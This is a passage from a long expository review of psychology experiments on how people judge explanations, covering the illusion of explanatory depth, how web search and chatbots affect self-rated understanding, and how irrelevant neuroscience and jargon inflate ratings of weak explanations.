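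The evidence for moderation was weaker than the evidence for the drop in understanding. Extremity changed by 0.13 points on a scale from 0 to 3, and by very little for two of the six policies. In the experiment with reasons, the difference between the two groups' changes in extremity was right at the usual threshold for statistical significance, so slightly different data could have reversed the conclusion.

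Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, repeated Fernbach and colleagues' work with more people. In three preregistered studies, they closely replicated the experiment on giving reasons twice, with 306 and 405 participants, and retested the donation experiment with 343. Explaining again lowered people's ratings of their own understanding, but it did not make their opinions less extreme or reduce their favoritism toward their own political side. Giving reasons for an opinion strengthened it, which agrees with older research but not with most of Fernbach and colleagues' results.

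Walker, Zhang and Cheng (2024), in *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism*, also did not find that people became more moderate. FORRT, which keeps a public record of replications, quotes them as finding that people took more extreme positions when they set out their understanding of a policy. The larger and more recent studies thus support the effect on understanding but give little reason to expect more moderate views.

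It makes sense that people can lose confidence in their understanding of a policy but keep their opinion of it. Fernbach and colleagues noted that a reason for a political opinion may appeal to a rule, a value or a feeling, none of which requires knowing how the policy works. In 2022 Steven Sloman, one of Fernbach's coauthors, and Marc-Lluís Vives examined the role of protected values, which people refuse to trade for other benefits. For example, someone who opposes the death penalty because they believe the state must never kill can admit to knowing little about its effect on crime and have no reason to change their mind. Being unable to say how a carbon tax would reduce emissions gives a person more reason to reconsider if they support the tax only because they expect it to do so.

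### From one's own knowledge to other people's explanations

We can draw conclusions from these experiments about how people judge explanations from others only if we assume that people use their sense of their own understanding to judge them, which is plausible. A reader who believes she already knows how a vaccine works may not notice that an article leaves out a step, because she feels able to fill it in. But the same confidence could make her harder to persuade if the article contradicts what she thinks she knows. We therefore can't tell from the illusion alone whether people will accept too many explanations or too few.

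Two studies that Zemla and Corral cite are more relevant to how people judge explanations, because the participants received information from someone else. In one, people read a flawed scientific report and rated how well they understood the mechanism it described. People who did poorly on the cognitive reflection test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, rated their understanding higher than people who did well. In the other, some participants watched a video of a pilot landing a plane and became more confident that they could land one safely themselves, although a professional pilot called the video "100% useless".

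## Ratings of one's own understanding after using a search engine or a chatbot

Someone who looks up how a zipper works with a search engine or chatbot may afterward feel better informed, be able to explain zippers herself, or notice when somebody else explains them wrongly. Researchers have measured all three outcomes, though rarely in the same experiment, and a gain in one doesn't guarantee a gain in the others. The feeling of being informed is probably the easiest to produce, but noticing errors matters most to someone who has to judge an explanation.

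### Searching the web

The best-known experiments on search engines are in *Searching for Explanations* (2015), by Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil. Some people looked up the answers to questions about how things work, such as zippers, while others answered without the internet. Both groups then rated how well they could answer new questions on unrelated subjects, such as why cloudy nights are warmer. The people who had searched gave themselves higher ratings. These ratings were not a sign of learning, because the answers they had looked up did not help with the new questions.

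Fisher and colleagues found that searchers were still more confident when both groups had the same content and similar amounts of time, which suggests that the searchers hadn't just read better explanations or spent longer on them. They concluded that people mistake information they can easily find for knowledge in their own heads. They also saw the same rise in confidence when the search turned up no useful answer. In that case, the rise can't come from a general boost in confidence after finding an answer, which would be the reverse of what Meyers found when people failed to explain helicopters.

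In *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, Eliseev and Marsh (2023) replicated the effect in four experiments. People who searched for explanations rated their ability to explain higher than people who only read the same explanations. Pictures on the web pages did not account for the difference. In the last experiment, some participants did not search but saw a list of search results with short previews before reading the explanations. They were as confident as the people who had searched. Eliseev and Marsh suggest that the preview makes the full text feel familiar, and that readers mistake this familiarity for knowledge. Familiarity with a text explains confidence about its subject well, but it explains Fisher and colleagues' result for unrelated subjects less well.

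### Comparing confidence with performance

Higher confidence is a mistake only if people perform worse than they expect. Mattes and Pieschl (2022) point out in *An Alignment of Standards Enhances Metacognitive Judgment Accuracy in Explanatory Knowledge Tasks* that Fisher and colleagues never had people answer the questions, so they couldn't show that the searchers overestimated themselves.

Mattes and Pieschl had 166 people write explanations, some with the web and some without, and allowed 15 minutes for each. Before and after writing, participants rated from 1 to 7 how confident they were in giving a good answer. Two raters, who didn't know which answers people had written with the web, scored them from 0 to 7. Subtracting the score from the confidence rating gives a measure of overestimation:

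overestimation = confidence rating − score for the answer

Before writing, people overestimated themselves by an average of 0.60 points with the web and 0.25 points without it. After writing, the averages were 0.55 and 0.25. The differences are small (*d* = 0.19 and 0.16), well below the *d* of 0.55 that Pieschl found in an earlier study. The reported p-values of .031 and .035 match one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. Neither difference would be significant with the more common two-tailed test.

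These participants could consult the web while they wrote, so they were overestimating what they could do with its help. Fisher and colleagues studied a different mistake, which was whether people overestimate what they know from memory.

Mattes and Pieschl then showed participants the raters' scoring guide, which gave top marks only to answers that included all the important elements and explained how they depend on one another. On the next questions, people judged their performance fairly accurately, although their answers were no better than before. Everyone received the guide halfway through, so practice might have improved their judgments, but a comparison in one sample between people who had the guide and people who didn't gave similar results. Some apparent overconfidence may therefore be a disagreement about standards. A person who is happy with two sentences about tornadoes may know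 exactly what she can write but expect less of an explanation than the raters do.

### Asking a chatbot or reading the same text

A search engine returns pages that the user still has to choose and read, while a chatbot writes the explanation itself. Aslanov and Felmer (2025), in *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI*, tested whether getting explanations from a chatbot also affects what people think they can explain. They gave 102 university students four general-knowledge questions, such as how zippers work. One group put the questions to a customized version of ChatGPT, which returned explanations the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT beforehand. Another group read the same explanations on a screen without knowing where they came from. A control group received no explanations.

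The students then rated on a seven-point scale how good an explanation they could give, wrote it, and rated what they had written. Ratings fell most in the chatbot group, by 0.54 points more than among the readers and 0.90 points more than in the control group. The chatbot users also wrote shorter explanations than the readers. *Overconfidence without Understanding*, the preprint about the experiment, reports that their explanations were less accurate, as judged by human coders and by computer measures such as similarity in meaning.

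Chatbot users normally ask different questions and get different answers, so if they then explained zippers badly, the chatbot might have given them a bad explanation. In this experiment, both groups had the same texts available, so the difference must come from how they received the information or what they did with it. Perhaps the chatbot users read less carefully because they felt they could always ask again. But the groups also differed in what they knew about the source, and the experiment can't separate the effect of asking from the effect of knowing that the answer came from ChatGPT. Adding a group that read the texts with ChatGPT named as the source would help to separate the two effects.

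The larger drop doesn't necessarily mean that the chatbot made students feel more knowledgeable. Suppose both groups predicted a 5, but the readers later rated their explanations a 4 and the chatbot users rated theirs a 3.5. The chatbot users' drop would be half a point larger, although they had started out no more confident. They would still have been more overconfident, because they had become worse at explaining and hadn't noticed until they tried.

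With about 34 of the 102 students in each group, a comparison between two groups has only about a 50% chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation, although asking each student four questions makes the ratings somewhat more precise. The reported standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.04 to 1.04 points for the difference between chatbot users and readers, so the true difference could be negligible or quite large. Small studies also tend to overestimate the effects they detect. With this standard error, a difference has to reach about 0.5 points to be significant, so the researchers could have detected a true difference of 0.3 only if chance had inflated it. The evidence for a difference from the control group is stronger, but that comparison is less informative about chatbots because the control group had nothing to read. The result is a good reason to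 repeat the experiment with more students and more questions.

### Chatbot summaries and web links

*Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven much larger experiments, with 10,462 participants in total. In most of them, people learned about a practical topic, such as planting a vegetable garden, from either a chatbot or a list of web links, and then wrote advice for a friend. The chatbot users put less effort into their advice, which was shorter, more generic and contained fewer facts. Other people, who didn't know how the writers had learned about the topic, found the chatbot users' advice less helpful and were less willing to follow it.

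The differences in the advice might have arisen because Google gave people more varied information. To test this, the researchers allowed 1,979 people a single query and showed them all the same facts, either as linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. In another experiment, everyone used Google, but only some learned from its AI-written overview. The differences persisted in both experiments, which Hedrih (2026) describes in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*.

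*Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* (Melumad, 2025) reports that chatbot users rated their own learning lower than web users rated theirs. This contradicts the idea that the easier it is to get an explanation, the more people think they know. It also seems to conflict with *Search Fluency Mistaken for Understanding* (Hamilton and Qi, 2023), which reports that easy retrieval from the internet inflates people's confidence in their own knowledge.

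The findings may conflict partly because the studies used different comparison groups. Fisher and colleagues compared searching with reading a text that someone else had supplied, and the searchers felt more knowledgeable. Melumad and Yun compared using a chatbot with using web links, and the web users felt they had learned more. In both cases the group that had done more to find information gave the higher ratings, so people may judge how much they know partly by how much they have done to find out. This would have been a reasonable guide in Melumad and Yun's experiments, where the web users also wrote better advice, but a poor one for Fisher and colleagues' participants, who were rating their knowledge of subjects they hadn't looked up.

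Melumad and Yun's results have some limitations. Chatbot users generally spent less time learning, so some may have learned as much per minute and stopped sooner. As Hedrih notes, participants were paid regardless of the quality of their advice, and people with their own vegetable garden might have tried harder. Some of the measures are also debatable. The researchers count the greater variety among web users' texts as originality, but if most vegetables need sun, good advice to gardeners will often be similar.

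Adding sources to the chatbot's answers did little to help. In an experiment with about 800 participants and a version of ChatGPT that gave links, only about one in four people clicked on even one, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy*. The psychologist Daniel Oppenheimer, commenting on the work, said that people who follow the links or check the facts could regain some of the benefits of a web search.

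Other researchers have found that AI helps people learn. *The calculator analogy* cites four meta-analyses from 2025 that link language models to moderate or large gains in achievement, but it describes the evidence as provisional. The type of chatbot also seems to matter. The University of Copenhagen (2025) reports an experiment that compared ChatTutor, a chatbot designed for learning, with ChatGPT and with ordinary teaching without AI. Of the 175 students, those who used ChatTutor learned the most, and the researchers found the same with 234 high school students. Melumad and Yun's experiments therefore don't show that chatbots always make knowledge shallower.

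Students' impressions of how much they have learned can be misleading. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes a study in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported more mental engagement than a comparison group that studied in traditional ways, but did worse on a test.

### Noticing errors when an AI helps

In all the experiments above on asking or searching for explanations, researchers looked at how people felt or what they could write, not at whether they noticed errors. To test whether people notice errors, researchers need a task in which the AI is sometimes wrong.

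In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues had 246 people solve 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test with the help of ChatGPT and then estimate how many they had got right. On average, participants scored about 3 points higher than earlier test-takers without AI, but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. A second study with 452 people gave similar results. The usual Dunning–Kruger pattern, in which the weakest performers overestimate themselves most, disappeared, and overestimation was common at every level of performance.

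People who knew more about AI were more confident but judged their scores less accurately. Familiarity with AI may make people trust the chatbot more. But questionnaires on AI literacy usually ask people to rate their own knowledge, and those who overrate their knowledge may also overrate their test scores. A correlation can't show which explanation is right, or whether teaching people about AI would make their self-assessments worse.

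It's also unclear whose ability the participants misjudged. PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* reports that they often pasted the problems into the chat and accepted the answers with little checking. A person who does this is estimating the AI's score. If the AI had solved all 20 problems, the same confident estimates would have been about right, even though the participants were no better at logic. The article mentions the illusion of explanatory depth as a possible cause, because a fluent explanation may make people feel that they solved a problem themselves. That is plausible, but people who simply trusted ChatGPT would make the same mistake without feeling that they understood anything.

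Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) found in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* that people who used an AI search tool finished their tasks faster than people who used a traditional search engine. Their decisions were about as accurate as the other group's when the AI was right, but they relied on it too much when it was wrong. In a second experiment, color-coded highlighting in the AI's answers helped people detect errors and make more accurate decisions.

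## Experiments that add irrelevant neuroscience to an explanation

In the experiments described so far, people mostly judged their own knowledge. To study how people judge others' explanations, researchers can change one feature of a text and see whether the ratings change. In the best-known experiments of this kind, they add a sentence about the brain that explains nothing. People tend to rate explanations higher when they include such a sentence, which psychologists call the seductive allure effect.

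### The original experiment

Deena Weisberg, Frank Keil and others published the first of these experiments in 2008. One of their 18 items was about the "curse of knowledge". People read a list of facts that about half the population knows and estimate how many others know each one. They guess too high for the facts they know themselves. For example, someone who knows that Hartford is the capital of Connecticut might say that 80% of people know it. Participants then read one of four explanations, roughly as follows.

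| | Good explanation | Circular explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Without neuroscience | People find it hard to see things from another point of view, so they assume that others know what they know. | People make more errors about what others know than about what they know themselves. |
| With neuroscience | Scans show that the cause is a frontal lobe circuit involved in self-knowledge. People find it hard to see things from another point of view, so they assume that others know what they know. | Scans show that the cause is a frontal lobe circuit involved in self-knowledge. People make more errors about what others know than about what they know themselves. |

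The good explanation gives a cause, while the circular one only repeats that people misjudge what others know. The sentence about the brain improves neither, because every mental process happens somewhere in the brain, and naming the place doesn't explain why people overestimate what others know rather than underestimate it.

The researchers asked 81 novices, 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts to rate how satisfying explanations were, from −3 to 3. Novices gave good explanations about the same average rating without neuroscience (0.86) as with it (0.90), but adding neuroscience raised their average rating of circular explanations from −0.73 to 0.16. The gap between good and circular explanations shrank from 1.59 points to 0.74, which suggests that the neuroscience made novices less likely to notice the circularity.

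The students also rated circular explanations higher when they contained neuroscience, despite taking a class on the brain. Neuroscience did not raise the experts' ratings of circular explanations, and it lowered their ratings of good ones.

### Length, wording and the choice of science

Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015), in *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing*, pointed out that adding the brain sentence had also changed the structure of the explanations and made them longer. In the plain version of a circular explanation, the restatement came straight after the word "because", where it was easy to spot. In the neuroscience version, the brain information came after "because" and the restatement followed in a separate sentence, which could have hidden the circularity whatever the added words were about.

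To deal with the first problem, Fernandez-Duque and colleagues put the brain sentence at the end and left the rest of the explanation unchanged. They ran four experiments with a total of 385 students. In the first, the brain sentence raised ratings by 0.88 points on a seven-point scale, for both good and circular explanations. In the second, some explanations ended with an irrelevant social science sentence of similar length. Neuroscience raised ratings by 0.48 points compared with no addition, and social science by only 0.18, which was not statistically significant. In the third, explanations with neuroscience were rated 0.33 points higher than those with irrelevant sentences from genetics, physics and other natural sciences, and they were rated higher again in the fourth.

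These results suggest that neither length nor the prestige of natural science explains the whole effect. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues propose that people see the brain as the engine of the mind, and therefore as the best explanation of anything mental. But readers may also have given lower ratings to explanations with sentences from other fields because those sentences seemed less relevant, which would be a reasonable response. In one item, about how people rotate objects in their minds, the brain sentence described activity in the participants' brains, whereas the social science sentence was about how industrialization affects people's perception of complex objects.

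Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, raised this objection and controlled for length in another way. They wrote short and long versions of each explanation, both with and without neuroscience, and padded the long versions without neuroscience using only psychological terms. More than 300 participants rated long explanations 0.22 points higher than short ones, and explanations with neuroscience 0.23 points higher than those without. The two effects were independent, so the preference for longer explanations doesn't account for the preference for neuroscience. In a further experiment, plain phrases such as "brain scans" raised ratings about as much as technical ones such as "fMRI scans", which suggests that the effect doesn't depend on jargon.

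### Information from more basic sciences

An explanation is reductive if it accounts for something in terms of smaller parts or more basic processes, as when a chemist explains how a molecule behaves by describing its atoms. Explaining the mind by the brain is also reductive, so people might like neuroscience because they like reductive explanations in general. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor examined this possibility in *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, and published a larger study in *Cognition* in 2016. They added irrelevant information to explanations of phenomena from social science, psychology, neuroscience, biology, chemistry and physics. The information came from the next more basic field, such as chemistry for a question in biology.

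Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor (2018) reported in *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* that people rated explanations across the sciences more highly when they included irrelevant information. The effect was somewhat stronger when neuroscience was added to explanations in psychology, so neuroscience may have some extra appeal.

The 2018 paper also reports an experiment in which 82 people read scientific questions without explanations and chose the methods that could help answer them. They generally chose methods from the question's own field or the next more basic one, rather than choosing physics for everything. This is sensible, because chemistry, for example, often does explain biology. Reductive information may therefore be a useful cue to an explanation's quality, and the experimenters have copied it without the content that usually comes with it.

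But the general preference for reductive information may not be reliable. In *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025) could not reproduce it in three preregistered online experiments, although they used some of the original materials and procedures. They suggest that the effect is weaker than researchers thought and may be changing over time. In an earlier conference abstract on the work, *The Effects of Reductive Explanations, Scientific Topic, and Political Attitudes on Credibility*, Lonergan, Nagel and colleagues (2023) report that the results did not differ between politicized and other topics, or between liberal and conservative participants.

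FORRT's *The seductive allure is a reductive allure* lists one more attempt, a student project that also failed. It is a weaker reason for doubt than the three experiments by Wilson and colleagues, because the students also didn't find a significant difference between good and bad explanations, which had been particularly large in the original study. Their experiment may have been too small or too noisy to detect much.

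### Brain images

Some of the early concern about neuroscience was about brain scans, which are colorful and look like direct evidence. In 2008 David McCabe and Alan Castel reported that people rated the reasoning in descriptions of brain research higher when the descriptions came with a brain image than when they came with a bar chart.

The comparison between brain images and bar charts was not entirely fair. One invented study concluded that watching television could improve math skills because television and arithmetic both activate the temporal lobe. The bar chart showed only the total activity in that lobe, while the brain image also showed that the active areas had similar shapes and positions, which gives the conclusion slightly more support. People who rated the version with the image higher may have been responding to this extra information.

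McCabe and Castel found their largest effect in an experiment with a BBC news article about using brain scans to detect lies. People who saw the article with a brain image agreed with its conclusion more, by 0.26 points on a four-point scale. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, repeated this experiment ten times with 1,971 people. When they combined their results with the original ones, the image raised agreement by only 0.07 points (95% confidence interval: 0.00 to 0.14).

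Michael and colleagues also ran five replications of Weisberg and Keil's experiment to test whether people had become more skeptical of neuroscience in general since 2008. The replications included about 800 people and used only the circular explanations. Neuroscience text again made the explanations more satisfying, by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale when the replications were combined with the original result.

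The image may have had little effect because the news article was already about brain scans, so even people who didn't see the image had read some neuroscience. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues' first experiment fits this idea, because an image raised ratings by only 0.05 points when the explanation already contained a sentence about the brain. Michael and colleagues suggest another reason, that a picture of the frontal lobes may mean no more than an ink blot to someone who doesn't know what the frontal lobes are.

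### How large the effect is

Bennett and McLaughlin (2023), in *Neuroscience Explanations Really Do Satisfy (NERDS)*, combined 60 experiments from 28 publications, with 13,088 participants. On average, neuroscience raised ratings and other judgments by 0.25 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.31), measured with Hedges' *g*, a version of *d* corrected for small samples. With a difference of this size, there is about a 57% chance that a randomly chosen person who saw the neuroscience would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person who didn't, where 50% would mean no effect.

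The results varied widely. Bennett and McLaughlin estimate that the true effect in a new experiment could lie between −0.22 and 0.72, and they attribute 87% of the variation to real differences between experiments. They also found signs of publication bias, so researchers may have left experiments with weak results unpublished. Without eight outlying experiments, the average effect fell to 0.20.

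Part of the variation comes from how the experiments were designed. Text had a stronger effect than images. The average effect was 0.28 when the same people judged material with and without neuroscience, and 0.18 when separate groups judged each version. Being able to compare the versions seems to strengthen the effect. In a 2013 experiment by Nicholas Schweitzer and colleagues, a brain image raised ratings by half a standard deviation among people who had already judged a version without one, but made no difference among people who saw the image first. People rarely see two versions of the same explanation in everyday life, so the effect there is probably closer to 0.18.

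The effect also depends on what researchers ask. It was 0.28 when separate groups rated satisfaction, quality or their own understanding, but only 0.09 when they reported how much the material convinced them. Bennett and McLaughlin noticed this difference after seeing the data, so it needs a separate test, but it is consistent with the finding that brain images have almost no effect on agreement. Irrelevant neuroscience may make a claim seem better explained without making people more likely to believe it.

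Prior beliefs probably affect agreement more than irrelevant neuroscience does. In *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, Scurich and Shniderman (2014) gave 150 Americans a news article about an invented brain-scanning study. In one version the results suggested that the death penalty deters crime, and in another that it doesn't. People rated the science more highly when the results supported their own view, and a second experiment with 149 people found the same for abortion. The experiments show that people readily criticize neuroscience when they dislike the conclusion, but they can't show whether neuroscience made the articles more persuasive, because all the articles contained it.

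Bennett and McLaughlin's average may overestimate how easily neuroscience misleads people, because when an experiment had several neuroscience conditions, they used the strongest, such as text with an image. They also combined the ratings of good and bad explanations, so the average doesn't show whether neuroscience makes people worse at telling the two apart.

### Neuroscience against quality

Several experiments varied both the quality of the explanation and whether it included neuroscience, so the two effects can be compared directly. All figures below are in points on a seven-point scale.

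| Experiment | Good instead of circular | Neuroscience instead of none |
|---|---|---|
| Original experiment (2008), novices | 1.16 | 0.47 |
| Fernandez-Duque and colleagues, first experiment | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Fernandez-Duque and colleagues, second experiment | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Weisberg and colleagues (2015), first experiment | 0.71 | 0.23 |

The quality of an explanation usually affected ratings more than irrelevant neuroscience did, but not always. The comparison also depends on how bad the bad explanations are. The bad explanations in these experiments were circular, and for the 2015 experiments Weisberg and colleagues chose items on which people in a pilot study had consistently rated the circular version lower. A subtler fault would probably have lowered ratings less, and neuroscience might then have had the larger effect.

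The later experiments don't support the original finding that neuroscience helps bad explanations most. In each of Fernandez-Duque and colleagues' first three experiments, neuroscience raised ratings of good and circular explanations by about the same amount, and the statistical model that best fitted Weisberg and colleagues' 2015 ratings didn't include a larger boost for bad explanations. The original result may therefore have come partly from the sentence structure that Fernandez-Duque and colleagues criticized. An equal boost for good and circular explanations would be a case of acceptance bias.

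Weisberg and colleagues also had 255 people choose the more satisfying of two explanations, one good and one circular, or say that they were equal. People chose the good one in 63.5% of trials when neither explanation contained neuroscience and in 72.0% when both did. If neuroscience made circularity harder to see, they should have done worse when both contained it. But when only the circular explanation contained neuroscience, they chose the good one in 51.7% of trials. Neuroscience can therefore mislead people without making circularity harder to see, because it gives the worse explanation an advantage when the better one doesn't contain it. This could easily happen outside the laboratory, where careful authors may leave out irrelevant brain scans that careless authors would include.

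The drop was clearest among university students. Online workers chose the good explanation about as often when only the circular one contained neuroscience as when neither did. Participants also explained their choices, and in 84% of the comments that mentioned the brain, they treated it as a strength. One person preferred an explanation because it was "talking about brain parts and stuff". Others objected, including a student who said that naming areas of the frontal lobe only states where the processing happens.

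### Expertise

General reasoning ability seems to do little to stop people from giving explanations credit for irrelevant neuroscience. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues gave students logic problems and puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In their second and third experiments, students who did well on these were mostly better at telling good explanations from circular ones, but irrelevant neuroscience generally raised their ratings as much as it raised other students'. Recognizing that the neuroscience is irrelevant may require knowledge of the subject.

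*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) reports ratings by 887 biology and biochemistry students at the University of Göttingen, collected between 2008 and 2022. Each student rated one version of the "curse of knowledge" explanation on a scale from −2 to 2.

| Average rating | Good explanation | Circular explanation | Difference |
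|---|---|---|---|
| Without neuroscience | 0.83 | −0.04 | 0.87 |
| With neuroscience | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

The students liked the good explanation best without neuroscience. The difference between the good and circular explanations was much smaller with neuroscience, mainly because students rated the good explanation lower. The sentence about the brain may have distracted them from the real cause, or they may have marked the explanation down for including something irrelevant. The experiment used only one item, and results varied so much from year to year that the pattern became stable only after about 400 ratings.

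Väth and colleagues then ran a preregistered online study with all 18 items and 430 people, who ranged from those without a high school diploma to professors of neuroscience. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated good explanations 0.89 on average and circular ones 0.20. Adding irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings most among less expert people, and again there was no clear sign that it raised ratings of circular explanations more than those of good ones.

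In Väth and colleagues' study, experts were not significantly better than other people at telling good explanations from circular ones, and some gave circular explanations 2 or 3 points. This conflicts with a 2019 study by Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor, in which experts gave good explanations an average of 1.53 and bad ones −0.66. The items may partly explain the difference. Average ratings in Väth and colleagues' study varied about as much between items as between good and circular explanations, so some phenomena may be easier to explain satisfyingly than others.

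Väth and colleagues' statistical model also gives estimates for each level of expertise. Among people whose highest qualification was a high school diploma, adding the brain sentence raised ratings about as much as replacing a circular explanation with a good one. Among people with a university degree outside the natural sciences, adding the brain sentence had a little over half the effect of improving the explanation, and among natural science graduates it had almost none. These figures are rough because the model assumes that the effect changes by the same amount from each level to the next, and because the levels combine general education with knowledge of neuroscience. Among people with a doctorate in neuroscience or a related field, the brain sentence lowered ratings.

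## Experiments that add jargon, labels or formulas

Irrelevant neuroscience can raise ratings of an explanation even when it is written in plain words. Researchers have also tested technical terms, invented names and equations that most readers can't follow. Earlier findings on jargon, the specialized vocabulary of a field, seemed to conflict. Psychologists found that it made explanations more satisfying, whereas researchers in science communication found that it made texts harder to understand.

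Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, noticed that the two groups had also used different materials. The psychologists had often added jargon to poor explanations and asked about satisfaction. The communication researchers had replaced plain words with jargon in fairly complete explanations and asked about comprehensibility. Cruz and Lombrozo varied all these factors systematically in nine preregistered experiments with 6,698 participants.

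### When jargon makes an explanation more satisfying

One question was why some candy gives off light when crushed. In the first experiment, all the explanations were circular, and each came in three versions.

| Version | Explanation of the light from crushed candy |
|---|---|
| No jargon | "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light" |
| Added jargon (paraphrased) | The candy is crushed and charged leptons collide, so visible light can come out as electromagnetic waves |
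| Replacement jargon | "Because charged leptons collide, visible electromagnetic waves can be released" |

Charged leptons are a family of particles that includes the electron. The version with replacement jargon was about as long as the plain one, and the version with added jargon was longer. The other topics were the crystals known as wine diamonds and a link between scented candles and bladder cancer. Participants read one explanation per topic, each in a different version, and rated them on seven-point scales.

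Two more experiments used the same topics with better explanations. "Minimal" explanations gave part of the mechanism, and "complete" ones gave every step from cause to effect. The complete explanation for candy, for example, began with the static electricity that builds up when hard sugar breaks. About 730 people took part in each experiment. The table shows by how many points jargon raised or lowered the average rating.

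| Explanation | Satisfaction, added jargon | Satisfaction, replacement jargon | Comprehensibility, added jargon | Comprehensibility, replacement jargon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | +0.68 | +0.40 | −0.10 (not significant) | −0.48 |
| Minimal | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Complete | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.39 | −0.55 | −0.83 |

Jargon made only the circular explanations more satisfying. It made the minimal and complete ones less satisfying, perhaps because it replaced plain words that readers had understood.

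Jargon made people worse at telling good explanations from bad ones. Without jargon, satisfaction ratings averaged about 4.4 for complete explanations and 2.8 for circular ones, a difference of 1.6 points. With jargon, the difference was about 0.8 points. Complete and circular explanations were tested in separate experiments, but a later experiment with 1,014 people and five topics included both and had a similar result. Jargon raised satisfaction with circular explanations by 0.80 points and had no clear effect on complete ones. In most of the later neuroscience experiments, by contrast, the added sentence raised ratings of good and circular explanations about equally.

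### Filling a gap with a word

Cruz and Lombrozo think that laypeople notice when a plain circular explanation leaves something out, but that when the explanation contains a technical term, laypeople assume the term stands for the missing part. For example, someone who reads that scented candles lead to bladder cancer by changing "base excision repair" (a way cells mend their DNA) may assume that this process connects the candles to the cancer, without knowing what the process is.

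To test this, Cruz and Lombrozo asked the 1,014 participants to rate how far each explanation had gaps. Jargon lowered these ratings for circular explanations and had a weaker effect on the ratings for complete ones. The next experiment tested whether people were learning something from the terms. The researchers rearranged the letters of real jargon, so that "hydrolysis and acidogenesis" became "dryholysis and egenacidosis". The 509 participants still found circular explanations more satisfying and less full of gaps with the invented words than without them. But satisfaction rose only about half as much as with real jargon, so people may have got some information, or some reassurance, from the real terms.

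Cruz and Lombrozo then put the explanations into invented posts laid out like those on the social media platform X. They also replaced any words that might have given readers a clue, turning "base excision repair" into "bensatonicity". The 1,012 participants saw two practice posts, one with jargon and one without, and then rated a third post on a new topic, which contained jargon for about half of them.

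The researchers used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through another measured variable. Jargon lowered gap ratings by 0.44 points, and each additional point on the gap scale went with 0.65 points less satisfaction. The effect through perceived gaps was therefore:

0.44 × 0.65 ≈ 0.29 points

Jargon had no remaining effect on satisfaction once the analysis controlled for perceived gaps. In the experiment with real jargon, the gap ratings accounted for a little over half of jargon's effect on satisfaction with circular explanations.

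Mediation analysis can't show that noticing fewer gaps caused people to be more satisfied. The researchers controlled who saw jargon, but not who noticed gaps, and participants rated gaps and satisfaction one after the other. Someone who liked a post for another reason might have said it had fewer gaps. If jargon satisfies people by seeming to fill gaps, it should also have made the minimal explanations more satisfying, since they left out part of the mechanism. It didn't, but Cruz and Lombrozo didn't ask about gaps in that experiment, so readers may not have noticed any.

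Cruz and Lombrozo conclude that the perceived expertise of an explanation's author can't account for why jargon made circular explanations more satisfying but not complete ones. Jargon raised ratings of the author's expertise for both kinds of explanation. If perceived expertise were the whole cause, complete explanations should have become more satisfying too.

That argument is weaker if something else cancels the benefit of seeming expert. Added jargon lowered the comprehensibility of complete explanations by 0.55 points, but of circular ones by only 0.10. Readers may always give the author some credit for technical terms and take some away when the text becomes harder to follow. The results of the first three experiments roughly fit this account, since jargon generally did less for satisfaction where it hurt comprehensibility more. Deciding between the two accounts requires an experiment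 that changes how many gaps people notice.

### Making people notice the gap

Cruz and Lombrozo tried two ways of doing this. In one experiment, 1,026 people rated a complete or circular explanation, spent at least 30 seconds answering a question about it, such as "How do dangerous chemicals induce changes in cell replication?", and rated it again. Only the complete explanations contained the answer. In the other experiment, 512 people rated four circular explanations, wrote their own explanation of each phenomenon, and then rated the originals again. The table gives the results for circular explanations, calculated from the published estimates.

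| Task between the two ratings | Change in satisfaction, with jargon | Change in satisfaction, without jargon | Advantage of jargon before | Advantage of jargon after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering a question | −0.22 | +0.19 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Writing an explanation | −0.42 | +0.13 | 1.08 | 0.53 |

Both tasks roughly halved the advantage of jargon. The drop in satisfaction with jargon-filled explanations went together with a rise in the number of gaps people reported, as the theory predicts. A general loss of confidence, like the one Meyers found after people tried to explain zippers or helicopters, can't fully account for the results, because satisfaction with the plain versions rose.

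That rise is a problem for the remedy because the plain explanations were just as circular as before, yet nearly half of the narrowing after the follow-up question came from people rating them more highly. The follow-up questions for explanations with jargon also contained jargon, which may have made those questions seem harder. Neither experiment had a group that rated everything twice with no task in between. In the writing experiment, the second set of questions was about explanations people had read earlier, and some people may have forgotten which ones contained jargon. This alone would have made their ratings of the two kinds more alike.

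In the experiment with follow-up questions, jargon raised satisfaction with complete explanations by 0.13 points. The increase is small, but it means jargon's effect isn't limited to circular explanations.

### Expecting too much of one's own explanation

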